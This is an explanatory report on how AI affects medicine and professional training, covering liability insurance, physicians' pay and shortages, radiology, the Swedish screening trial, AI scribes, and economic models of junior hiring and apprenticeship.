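Many insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover an error by software like any other error. Insurers call this exposure "silent AI" and have begun to exclude it. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies, the latter of which cover professional mistakes. He warns brokers that most of their clients haven't checked their coverage.

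AI exclusions could be hard to apply. If a policy excludes claims "arising out of" AI, it isn't obvious whether the exclusion applies to a claim against a physician who misread a scan after seeing the AI's opinion. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage. John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A clinic that uses AI in most of its visits could have little coverage left.

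*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November the AMA called for federal and state laws that protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance. If a hospital or insurer requires the use of a particular product, the AMA wants that institution to be responsible for the product's errors. It argues that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand and prevent the harm.

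The AMA has an obvious interest in this principle, but it is sensible and doesn't always favour physicians. It would hold the physician partly responsible for the Paxlovid error, which he or she could have caught in seconds, and would shift responsibility for an error caused by a flawed update to the developer, which can correct every copy at once.

Europe's 2024 directive on defective products covers makers of software, including AI. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* notes that, under the directive, victims won't have to prove a specific fault in the algorithm. The directive's effect will depend on how each country writes it into national law.

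American health systems and the leading AI developers are still bargaining over who will control and answer for AI agents, in what Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI called a "standoff" (Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). The low price of the models helps explain the standoff. A developer that charges 32 cents for a visit can't take on $3 of liability without raising its price about tenfold. The developer can more cheaply assign the risk to the clinic, whose fee already includes something for malpractice.

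### Does the fee buy someone to hold responsible?

Some of a professional's fee may pay for accountability. Arrow's patients have to trust advice they can't judge, so they may want it from someone who will suffer if it is careless. A physician can lose a lawsuit, her licence and her reputation, and she can be asked afterwards to explain her decisions. If patients pay partly for this accountability, an AI system that gives equally good advice without it is still an inferior product.

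Insurance can compensate injured patients without the physician paying, as it already does in most malpractice cases. Digital Diagnostics, which makes software that detects diabetic eye disease without a physician's reading, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries the system causes. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance, which Anderson sees as a possible sign that technology companies will accept a share of the liability.

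Insurance can also provide part of the incentive to be careful. An insurer can charge more for a poorly tested system or refuse to cover it, and a developer that pays for errors has a reason to fix them. But AI is harder to insure than physicians, because all copies of a system can fail at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 2,500 physicians who each handle 4,000 visits a year. At one harmful error in 100,000 visits, it expects 100 claims a year. If each claim costs $300,000, it needs $30 million in premiums, or $3 a visit. If one physician becomes ten times as error-prone, the expected cost rises by about $108,000. If a single AI system handles all 10 million visits and a bad update makes it ten times as error-prone, the expected cost rises by $270 million. The insurer would have to hold far more money in reserve or cap what it pays, so cover for the AI would cost more than $3 a visit even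 if the AI were as safe as the physicians on average.

A physician, unlike an insurer, can explain a decision to the patient and lose her licence over it, but this is meaningful only if she had the time and information to change the outcome. Five minutes of her review costs $10.85. A signature alone costs perhaps $5.17, made up of $3 for the risk and $2.17 for a minute of her time, and competition among physicians willing to sign would keep that price low. A signature without real review could not support a $43 fee for the physician's work.

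Putting a physician's name on the prescription would also add little for the patient. Once a physician checks only 5 to 10 percent of Doctronic's renewals, she can't prevent errors in the rest. A patient injured by one of those errors would be relying on the company's insurance either way.

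## What has AI done to physicians' jobs and pay so far?

AI has not reduced the number of American physicians or their pay enough to show up in national figures. More than 80 percent of physicians use AI at work, about double the share in 2023, according to the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). They mostly use it to write notes and summarise documents. The government still expects a shortage of physicians. Radiologists are scarce and well paid, although a leading AI scientist predicted ten years ago that AI would replace them.

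### How much could replacing physicians save?

Gottlieb and colleagues used tax returns to measure physicians' pay, because they capture business income that surveys miss. In 2017 the average physician earned $350,000 and the median physician $265,000. Physicians' earnings made up 8.6 percent of national health spending.

That share limits how much the country could save on physicians' pay. According to HRSA's *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025), a brief from the federal agency that forecasts the health workforce, the United States spent $14,570 per person on health care in 2023. If physicians' share had not changed since 2017, about $1,250 of that was their pay. Health spending grew 7.5 percent in 2023. If AI did all of physicians' work for free, about 15 months of growth at that rate would bring spending back to its earlier level.

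Competition from AI could also lower physicians' pay without replacing them. Tradeoffs (2020), a health-policy news organisation, reported an estimate from an early draft of the same research that lowering physicians' pay to the level of lawyers' pay would cut health spending by about 2 percent.

Physicians' billings also cover staff, rent and equipment, so they are much larger than physicians' earnings. Gottlieb, Polyakova and colleagues put billings at one-fifth of health spending in *Government payments and labor market fundamentals combine to drive physicians' high earnings*. AI would have to replace the whole practice, including the nurses, to save that much.

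| Change | Share of health spending | Per person, at 2023 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians earn as much as lawyers | About 2% | $290 |
| Physicians' work costs nothing | 8.6% | $1,250 |
| Everything physicians bill for costs nothing | About 20% | $2,900 |

Other uses of AI in health care might save as much as replacing physicians. Sahni, Stein and colleagues estimated in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending* that the AI of 2022 could save 5 to 10 percent of US health spending within five years. Much of that would come from running hospitals and practices better. In one hospital, the operating rooms were fully booked but in use only about 60 percent of the time. AI scheduling increased the open time in the schedule by 30 percent, which lets the same surgeons operate on more patients. Three of the four researchers are consultants, and they acknowledge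 that much of their evidence comes from experience with clients rather than controlled studies.

Physicians also affect spending through the tests, drugs and operations they order, so any savings on their pay could disappear if AI ordered care as freely as it did in the Stanford study.

### What the official forecasts leave out

HRSA projects a shortage of 141,160 full-time physicians in 2038, about one for every seven active today. The projected shortage affects 30 of the 35 specialties the agency examined, according to Becker's ASC's *How the workforce shortage is affecting physicians in 10 stats*.

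HRSA's forecast comes from a computer model that simulates individual people. Simulated physicians cut their hours, move and retire as real ones do now, and new graduates arrive at the current rate. Simulated patients use as much care as similar people use today. The model calculates how many physicians that care would require if clinics kept their current staffing patterns. HRSA's *Health Workforce Projections Dashboard* defines demand as depending on both how patients seek care and what they are able and willing to pay for.

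HRSA's health workforce model does not include any effect of AI. *XIII. HWSM Validation, Strengths and Limitations, and Improvement* (2025) lists AI among the trends that could make the forecast wrong and says it could "profoundly transform health care", but gives no estimate of the effect. HRSA's alternative scenarios cover earlier or later retirement, 10 percent more or fewer graduates, and better access to care, but not AI. The model also doesn't adjust pay in response to shortages, although HRSA expects that higher pay would attract more workers and reduce demand.

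Even without AI, the forecasts vary widely. HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2024) projected a shortage of 187,130 physicians in 2037, 46,000 more than the newer figure for 2038. *The National Physician Shortage* (2025) compares HRSA's earlier figures with the Association of American Medical Colleges' forecast of a shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 physicians by 2036.

A newer model from the AAMC and the research organisation RAND is more useful for estimating AI's possible effects because it lets users change who provides care. Its preliminary results, presented in 2024, suggested that moving tasks from physicians to other staff could greatly reduce the shortage in primary care but would help less in other specialties. AI might have a similar effect if it took over some of those tasks. HRSA's figure is best read as an estimate of how many more physicians the country would need if medicine kept working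 as it does now.

### Radiology ten years after Hinton's advice

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

An American student who ignored him and started medical school that year would have finished training as a radiologist in about 2025. In September 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015, and that vacancy rates were at a record high. Residency programs offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, 4 percent more than the year before. At the Mayo Clinic, the number of radiologists had grown by 55 percent since 2016, to more than 400.

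Consumer prices rose by about a third over the decade, so radiologists' real pay grew by only about a tenth. It might have grown faster without AI, but there is no way to observe that. Still, these figures rule out the collapse in demand that Hinton's advice implied.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Reading images is a smaller part of a radiologist's job than outsiders tend to assume. Dhanoa and colleagues (2013) observed radiologists at hospitals in Vancouver and found that they spent about 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, performing procedures, teaching and talking to other physicians.

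Demand for scans also grew. Mousa notes that the use of imaging in the United States rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, while digital images were replacing film and making each scan faster to read. More recently, radiologists have struggled to keep up. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) cites a Neiman Health Policy Institute study that found patients' wait for outpatient scan results more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. With waits that long, radiologists who work faster mostly shorten them.

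Regulation and software design also kept physicians involved. US law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. Most FDA-cleared radiology software only assists the radiologist, for example by marking a possible lung nodule or moving an urgent scan to the front of the queue. Many tools look for a single problem, so the radiologist still has to examine the rest of the scan.

### What could change this

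Newer tools cover much more of a scan. In September 2026 the FDA cleared DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, which uses a general-purpose imaging model to find and locate many kinds of abnormality (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)), but the radiologist still writes the report.

Other companies want AI to write the first draft. Aidoc, Mosaic Clinical Technologies and Harrison.ai all have "breakthrough" status from the FDA for such software; Harrison.ai announced its status in late November 2026 (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*). This status speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sales. Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) reported that, in June 2026, the FDA had not yet authorised any of the drafting tools the article covered, although some radiology practices were already using them in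 research studies.

A drafting tool may save less time overall than its speed suggests. Mosaic's own figure, reported in AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*, is that radiologists interpreted chest X-rays 18 percent more efficiently with its software. If that means 18 percent more X-rays an hour, each one takes about 15 percent less time. Radiologists spend 36 percent of their time on interpretation, so even if the same gain applied to every type of scan, it would save about 5.5 percent of a working week, or less than three hours out of fifty.

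Some AI tools can report a scan without a radiologist, which removes the whole reading task. In 2022, the European Union cleared one such tool, Oxipit's ChestLink, for chest X-rays, according to The Verge Today's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that Vara gained certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal breast screening exams on its own in 32 European countries. Most screening exams are normal, so this could remove a large share of the work. Certification lets Vara offer the product, but national screening programs still have to decide whether to use it.

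To do the same in the United States, a hospital would need FDA clearance for the software and, for mammograms, a change in the law. It would also need a way to get paid, because Medicare's fee for reading a scan pays for a physician's work. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said in the spring of 2026 that AI could already replace many radiologists if regulators allowed it. Employers can therefore see the saving and may push for the rules to change.

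### How much labour the Swedish trial saved

The best evidence on how much AI can reduce radiologists' reading comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast screening program, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each exam a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier exams.

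Hernström and colleagues published the results for workload and cancer detection in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Gommers and colleagues published the results for interval cancers, those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, in *The Lancet* in 2026.

| | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
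| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have been slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the woman, so the lower rate of interval cancers also matters, because missed cancers often turn up later as interval cancers. The difference between the two interval cancer rates, 1.55 and 1.76, is small enough to be chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse, and it did.

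The AI saves little money because a screening mammogram is quick to read. At 50 exams an hour, 48,444 fewer readings free about 970 hours, or roughly half a year of one radiologist's time. At the family physician's rate of $130 an hour, that is worth about $126,000, or $2.40 per woman in the AI group. A radiologist's time costs more, but the saving would still be only a few dollars per woman, and the software has to cost less than that to pay for itself in labour. The 76 additional cancers it helped find are probably a better reason to buy it.

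American hospitals would save even less by copying the Swedish method, because it saves work by going from two readers to one, and usually only one radiologist reads each American mammogram. To cut the reading work, an American hospital would have to let the AI handle some exams alone. MASAI did not test this, since a radiologist still read every exam at least once. If the AI had handled half of the exams in the trial alone, the number of readings would have fallen by a further 26,500, to about 68 percent below the usual Swedish level.

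### What note-taking software does with the time it saves

AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the physician's note, have spread much faster than AI that diagnoses patients. Writing notes takes up a lot of a physician's day and requires little medical expertise, so if AI changes how many patients each physician sees, the change might start with scribes.

A randomised trial at UCLA (Lukac and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to their usual way of working. Relative to the control group, Nabla users spent 9.5 percent less time on notes. DAX Copilot users spent 1.7 percent less, a difference that could have been chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the effect could be larger in the visits where they did.

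Rotenstein and colleagues (2026) studied a larger group in *JAMA*, comparing clinicians at five academic medical centres who adopted scribes with those who did not. The adopters spent about 13 minutes less in the electronic record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, and they saw about half a patient more per week. The study did not randomly assign clinicians, so some of the difference may come from which clinicians chose to use a scribe.

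Thirteen minutes is 2.7 percent of eight hours. If every active physician saved that much time and spent it on patients, it would be like adding about 27,000 physicians, nearly a fifth of the shortage HRSA projects. But an extra half a visit a week is about 24 visits a year, for which Medicare would pay about $2,300 at the office-visit rate. Extra visits alone would not cover a clinic's cost for a scribe priced above $190 a month.

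Physicians seem to use most of the time AI saves them for something other than seeing more patients, perhaps finishing their notes earlier in the evening or spending longer with the patients they already have. Either could be well worth paying for, since HRSA cites a 2024 survey in which 49 percent of physicians reported burnout. These uses of the time would also help explain why the savings have not yet reduced the number of physicians that clinics need.

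### Signs of cuts

England is the clearest case of a health system planning for fewer staff than projected partly because of AI. Pulse's *Refreshed NHS workforce plan to include 'fewer staff than projected'* reports that the government rejected its predecessor's aim of expanding the National Health Service (NHS) workforce by 60 percent by 2037. *NHS to recruit fewer staff but more GPs, leaked plan suggests* (Dean, 2026) reports that a draft of the new plan, leaked in May 2026, relied more on AI and would recruit fewer staff. But the draft also said England might need up to 49,000 more general practitioners by 2035, as care moves out of hospitals.

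These are decisions about future hiring, so they show what the government expects from AI and other reforms but don't prove that the savings exist. The King's Fund, a health think tank, called the lower target a valid political choice but said the government had to justify it with realistic assumptions about productivity. The RCN, a nurses' union, found that NHS staff numbers grew in the year to March 2026 at the slowest rate in thirteen years, while the number of people aged 75 and over will rise by 19 percent over the next decade. Tight budgets could explain the slow growth even if AI had no effect.

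In the United States, Medicare's efficiency adjustment comes closest to a pay cut linked to technology, but it applies to most procedures, whether or not AI has changed them. Doctronic's AI prescription renewals cost patients far less than its video visits with a physician, though the two services differ.

Physicians may lose work to other people before they lose it to software. According to HRSA, the number of nurse practitioners in the United States grew by 38.5 percent between 2020 and 2024, from about 222,000 to 307,000. Most of this growth came before capable medical AI, so AI did not cause it, but it means that many more people could use AI to take on a family physician's tasks. Dranove and Garthwaite argue that this is most likely where a patient's information is purely physical, such as a blood sample or an image, and software can make the diagnosis. A clinician who has to get the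 information by talking with the patient is harder to replace.

### What Khosla, Khullar and Wachter expect

Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invests in health care, said in 2012 that machines would eventually replace 80 percent of doctors. More recently, in Khosla Ventures' *The Opportunity for AI in Healthcare is here now!*, he argues that the health system rations expertise because it is scarce and expensive, and that AI will soon provide it almost free. He predicts that well before 2030 every doctor could have five or more "AI interns" that take histories, adjust drug doses and check on patients between visits. Doctors could then look after at least twice as many patients for the same income.

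Khosla would keep the AI under a physician's full supervision for five to seven years, then under that physician's licence for another decade. A system that started in 2025 would therefore not practise alone until about 2040. He considers billing rules the biggest structural obstacle, because doctors won't supervise AI if they can't bill for the supervision.

His evidence is uneven. He cites a patient whose blood pressure fell by 30 points after 100 interactions with an AI over 90 days, for $15 a month, but he admits that one patient proves little. He also describes a service whose AI visits, including human oversight, cost a tenth as much as a typical clinic visit. If a clinic visit costs $95, an AI visit costs $9.50, which would pay for barely four minutes of a family physician's time and nothing else. That price is plausible only if doctors check visits very quickly or check only some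 of them.

Dhruv Khullar, a physician and health policy researcher at Weill Cornell, argues that AI could instead increase the number of clinicians in the long run. His article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (August 2026) is summarised in Weill Cornell Medicine's *How Will AI Impact the Future of the Clinical Workforce?* As cataract surgery and joint replacement became quicker and safer, many more people had them. He thinks AI could do the same for other kinds of care, especially if it is cheap, and could also create treatments that need new specialists. He expects clinicians to keep supervising high-stakes work because one mistake can ruin a patient's care, and the tasks AI can't do may become more valuable.

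The surgical examples support Khullar's argument less than they seem to, because a surgeon still performs every cataract operation. Growth in demand protects physicians only while each service takes some of their time. Khullar's argument depends on how long clinicians will remain part of each service, which is where he and Khosla disagree most.

Robert Wachter, the department chair who warned that AI could order too much care, takes a position between them. Interviewed in *'We Can't Afford All These Humans'* (Walker and Gorenstein, 2026), he is cautiously optimistic but calls the rise of AI in health care "the greatest experiment in the history of medicine". He remembers how badly hospitals handled the switch to electronic records two decades ago and sees signs that they have learned from it, including the rapid spread of AI scribes. He doesn't think scribes are revolutionising medicine,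 though.

In family medicine, whether AI leaves physicians short of work depends on how much it raises their productivity. HRSA expects the supply of family physicians to cover only 76 percent of demand in 2038, according to Becker's *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038*. If AI let each of them see a third more patients, the shortage would disappear and nobody would lose work. If it let them see twice as many, as Khosla predicts, they could cover 152 percent of demand. About a third of them would then have too little to do, unless patients used about 50 percent more care than HRSA expects.

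## Will new experts still be trained?

HRSA assumes in its forecast that new physicians will keep entering the profession at today's rate. That is a fairly safe assumption in medicine, where the government pays for much of the training. In law, consulting and software, employers train most beginners themselves, partly because beginners' work is useful to them.

### The training bargain

A new lawyer learns by reviewing contracts and checking documents while a partner corrects her, and that work funds her training. The economist Luis Garicano writes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, and that she accepts lower pay in return for what she learns. *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2019) models this bargain. In the model, an apprentice who has no cash and can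 leave at any time compensates the firm for her training by working too hard for little or no pay.

Suppose a firm pays a junior lawyer $225,000 a year, and a partner gives up $100,000 of billing to teach her. If clients pay $400,000 for her work, the firm comes out $75,000 ahead. If AI does half of that work instead, she brings in $200,000 and the firm loses $125,000 on her.

The firm might accept the loss if it could count on keeping her. But her skills are just as useful to other firms, and a rival can make her an offer as soon as she is skilled. To keep her, the firm has to match that offer, so most of the gain from the training goes to her. The economist Gary Becker used this reasoning to explain why firms won't pay for general skills. She would gladly pay for the training herself, but she has no savings, and banks won't accept her future judgement as collateral.

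Each firm therefore does best by hiring fewer juniors and recruiting its experts from firms that still train them, but this stops working once every firm does it. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) explains why neither firms nor workers can fix this alone. A firm ignores the effect of its automation on the profession's skills, and no single worker can offer a pay cut big enough to change the firm's plans. In the paper's model, the same economy can settle into a state in which juniors do many tasks and learn quickly, or one in which machines do most of the tasks and people learn little. Workers are better off in the first state, but firms' profits are about the same in both, so employers have little reason to return to the first.

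### What happens to growth

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, follows the effect over generations. The model is about tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people can't fully write down, such as a banker's sense that a set of figures looks wrong. In its latest form it works like this:

1. Everyone works for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Novices start out identical and have no savings. Experts differ in skill.
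2. Each expert's project contains a fixed number of routine tasks. Machines do some of them and novices do the rest.
3. A novice who works with an expert becomes exactly as skilled as that expert.
4. Each project needs more than one novice, so there aren't enough novices for every expert. The best experts get them, and the weakest run no projects.
5. The next generation therefore learns only from the better experts. Its average skill is higher, and output grows.

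In the long run, output grows by this factor in each generation:

1 + g = n^θ

Here n is the number of novices per expert, and θ measures how far the best experts stand above the rest. In Ide's illustration, n is 1.7 and θ is 0.5, so output grows by 30 percent per generation (1.7^0.5 = 1.30). If machines take over more of the routine tasks and n falls to 1.2, growth drops to about 10 percent.

Output rises at first, because the machines in this example are twice as productive as novices. The novices whom top experts no longer need also go to work for experts who previously had no novices. Putting Ide's numbers into the model's formula gives the following path.

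| Generations after the automation | Output compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 1 | +41% |
| 2 | +19% |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | −16% |

In this example, every novice keeps her job, but growth slows because more novices learn from weaker experts and later pass on what they learned. If automation left each expert needing only one novice, growth would eventually stop.

The best experts automate too much of the work that would train novices. Novices would pay to work with them, but they have no money, and a wage can't fall below zero. The top expert therefore prefers the machine even to a novice who works for free, including when the lost training is worth more than the extra output.

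The first version of the paper, from August 2025, also includes a rough calculation for the United States. It assumes growth of 2 percent a year, about two-thirds of which comes from passing on tacit knowledge. If AI automated 5 percent of entry-level tasks, annual growth would fall by about 0.05 percentage points. Automating 30 percent would lower it by about 0.35 points, leaving output about 7 percent higher after ten years but about 20 percent lower after a hundred. Ide says this is not a forecast. The calculation leaves out new junior jobs and assumes that today's kind of human expertise will keep its value for a century, which is uncertain given how fast AI is improving.

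The newer version adds a case in which the result reverses. Automation may save an expert so much time that she takes on more projects. If she needs three novices per project instead of four but runs three projects instead of two, she trains nine people rather than eight. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the loss of junior jobs better than this expansion.

### When an apprentice is still worth hiring

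Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* models a single firm and a single junior. AI makes juniors less attractive by doing the simple work that used to fund their training, but it also makes them more attractive by raising the productivity of fully trained people. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), the model implies that training is sure to be worthwhile if a fully trained person using AI produces more than 2.718 times as much as AI does alone.

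That number is the mathematical constant e, and a simplified version of the bargain shows where it comes from. Suppose a junior lawyer works without pay, can leave at any time, and values money a year from now 20 percent less than money today. She will stay as long as her skill grows by 20 percent a year, because the rise in what she could earn elsewhere then makes up for the lost pay. The firm's profit in today's money is the yearly value of her work at the start, multiplied by the number of years she takes to learn everything. The table is based on an assumed output of $300,000 a year once she is fully trained.

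| Value of her work at the start | Years of training | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 9.0 | $448,000 |
| $110,000 | 5.0 | $552,000 |
| $200,000 | 2.0 | $405,000 |
| $250,000 | 0.9 | $228,000 |

The firm earns most if the trainee starts out producing about $110,000 of work, which is the $300,000 she can produce once trained divided by 2.718, so it teaches her that much right away. AI that can do $50,000 worth of work changes nothing, since the firm would never have started her that low. AI that can do $200,000 worth forces the firm to start her higher than it would like. The training then lasts only two years, and the firm's $405,000 profit may not cover the cost of recruiting and preparing her. But if AI also doubled what she could produce once trained, to $600,000, the profit would be about $1.1 million.

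When the ratio is below 2.718, training is therefore no longer guaranteed to be profitable, but it may still continue. A firm could estimate the ratio for its own staff but would have to repeat the estimate for every new model.

The two theories differ on what goes wrong. In Garicano and Rayo's model, the firm and the junior share all the gains and losses, so an apprenticeship ends only when it no longer covers its costs. In Ide's model, top experts drop apprentices whose training is worth more than it costs, and later generations are worse off. Garicano and Rayo's model therefore suggests looking for professions in which AI is catching up with trained people. Ide's also gives reason to worry about a profession that hires as many juniors as ever but has fewer of them working for its best practitioners.

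### Are employers hiring fewer beginners?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

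Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the economy shows no sign of widespread job losses. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay did not adjust. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew where they use it mainly to help with their own work.

This matches the training story closely, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap in young workers' job growth between the most and least exposed occupations was 18 percentage points, and it shrinks to 9 after adjusting for the share of workers with a college degree. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. Something else may have hurt young graduates, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges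 teach, in which case adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) dates the decline to before ChatGPT's release, which makes it harder to attribute to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that exposed and unexposed jobs diverged before then, especially during the pandemic. They reply that exposed jobs were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews a related objection, that a general hiring slowdown hits the youngest workers hardest because they are looking for their first jobs.

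The pattern is weaker in government surveys than in the payroll data. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace most of the difference to education, health care and public administration. Using the national household survey up to September 2026, *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell by about an eighth relative to their employment in other jobs, compared with the same difference among older workers. But the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed.

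Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same survey to study unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one did not change these results.

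These findings can all be true. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses, so total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent. A graduate who manages a shop instead of joining an accounting firm is employed but isn't learning accounting. Unemployment figures are therefore a poor test of whether professions still train people.

Evidence from individual firms and other countries is mixed too. Ide cites a study in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes British research in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of juniors, and a Danish study that found no discernible effect on overall employment.

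For software, Garicano quotes an executive whose company no longer hired engineers below a level that usually takes three to seven years to reach. He also cites an analysis of LinkedIn profiles in which hiring of new graduates fell by 25 percent. He calls this hiring data only the weakest type of correlation, because he knows of no careful work that attributes the decline to AI. He lists economic cycles and corrections after over-hiring in 2021 among the likely causes. The ADP gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so a technology slump can't be the whole explanation.

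Employers are probably hiring fewer beginners for work exposed to AI, and AI probably explains some of the decline. Nobody has yet tracked which firms and mentors the displaced juniors end up with, so the most important step in Ide's model remains untested.

### Why medicine is different

Future physicians first go through medical school, largely at their own expense, and then residency, largely at public expense. Hospitals don't hire unlicensed beginners as physicians, so they can't respond to cheap AI by slowing that hiring.

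Medicare funding accounts for much of the limit on residency places. The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 capped the number of residents Medicare would support at most teaching hospitals at about the 1996 level. Congress has since added 1,000 places in a 2020 law and 200 in a 2022 law. The cap doesn't depend on the price of reading a scan or writing a note. Federal support averages about $184,000 per resident, and a first-year resident earns about $65,000, so a hospital that cut a funded place because AI now writes the notes would lose far more in support than it saved in salary.

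The protection is weaker for residency positions above the cap. Many hospitals train more residents than Medicare supports and pay for the extra ones themselves, partly because residents do a lot of the routine work on the wards. For those positions, the hospital makes much the same calculation as the law firm. If AI took over the notes and discharge letters, these positions would be the first at risk.

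There is little sign that people are turning away from medicine. The Association of American Medical Colleges counted 54,699 applicants to MD-granting schools for entry in 2025, about 5 percent more than the year before. The residency match, which assigns graduates to programs each March, offered 43,237 places in 2025 to 52,498 registered applicants. Radiology filled nearly all of its places, although Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists. Family medicine filled about 85 percent. Radiologists earn far more than family physicians, and that seems to have mattered more to applicants than exposure to AI.

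But most American graduates in the 2025 match started medical school in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and a student who has paid for four years of school is unlikely to give up on medicine. Avoidance would appear first in the choice of specialty. Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 Canadian medical students for *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (2019). A sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said they would not consider it because of anxiety about AI. American radiology programs still had enough applicants to fill their places.

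Trainees who get a place in a program may also get less practice than earlier trainees did. In the Swedish screening trial, AI cut the number of mammogram readings by 44 percent. A hospital that adopted the method would have fewer routine exams for its trainees to learn from unless it set some aside.

### Paying for practice

Most proposed remedies try to replace the money that juniors' routine work used to bring in. Garicano points to Singapore, where the government refunds up to 90 percent of wages when firms provide certified training, and suggests that competing firms could share training costs. In Kellogg Insight, Rayo considers contracts that keep juniors on low pay for longer after training, and public grants or loans. He would prefer universities to teach students enough to outperform AI on their first day of work, which would move the cost to students and taxpayers. None of these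 proposals comes with evidence that it would keep junior jobs open when AI can do the work.

American residency may be the best evidence for public funding. It has trained physicians for decades without relying only on the money their work brings in. It also shows the main risk, since a limit Congress set in 1997 still affects the number of places almost 30 years later.

Afrouzi and colleagues recommend combining a tax on the profits from automating existing tasks with a subsidy at the same rate for creating new ones. They warn that a general tax on AI could backfire, because experts also use AI to create work that juniors learn from. Ide suggests subsidising junior jobs that come with good mentors, or taxing or limiting some entry-level automation. A tax office would struggle to apply either plan, because the same chatbot may both replace juniors and teach them.

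The evidence that mentors matter is stronger. Ide cites research that used office closures and the later return to the office at a large American company as a natural experiment. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. This supports protecting junior workers' contact with experts, whatever tasks they do.

Another proposal is to have trainees do some work without AI. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts became good by working through cases unaided and getting things wrong. Afrouzi and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), who randomly assigned some participants to use AI and found that they gained less skill. The experiment can't show how much unaided practice a physician needs, or whether one who had less of it would catch up later.

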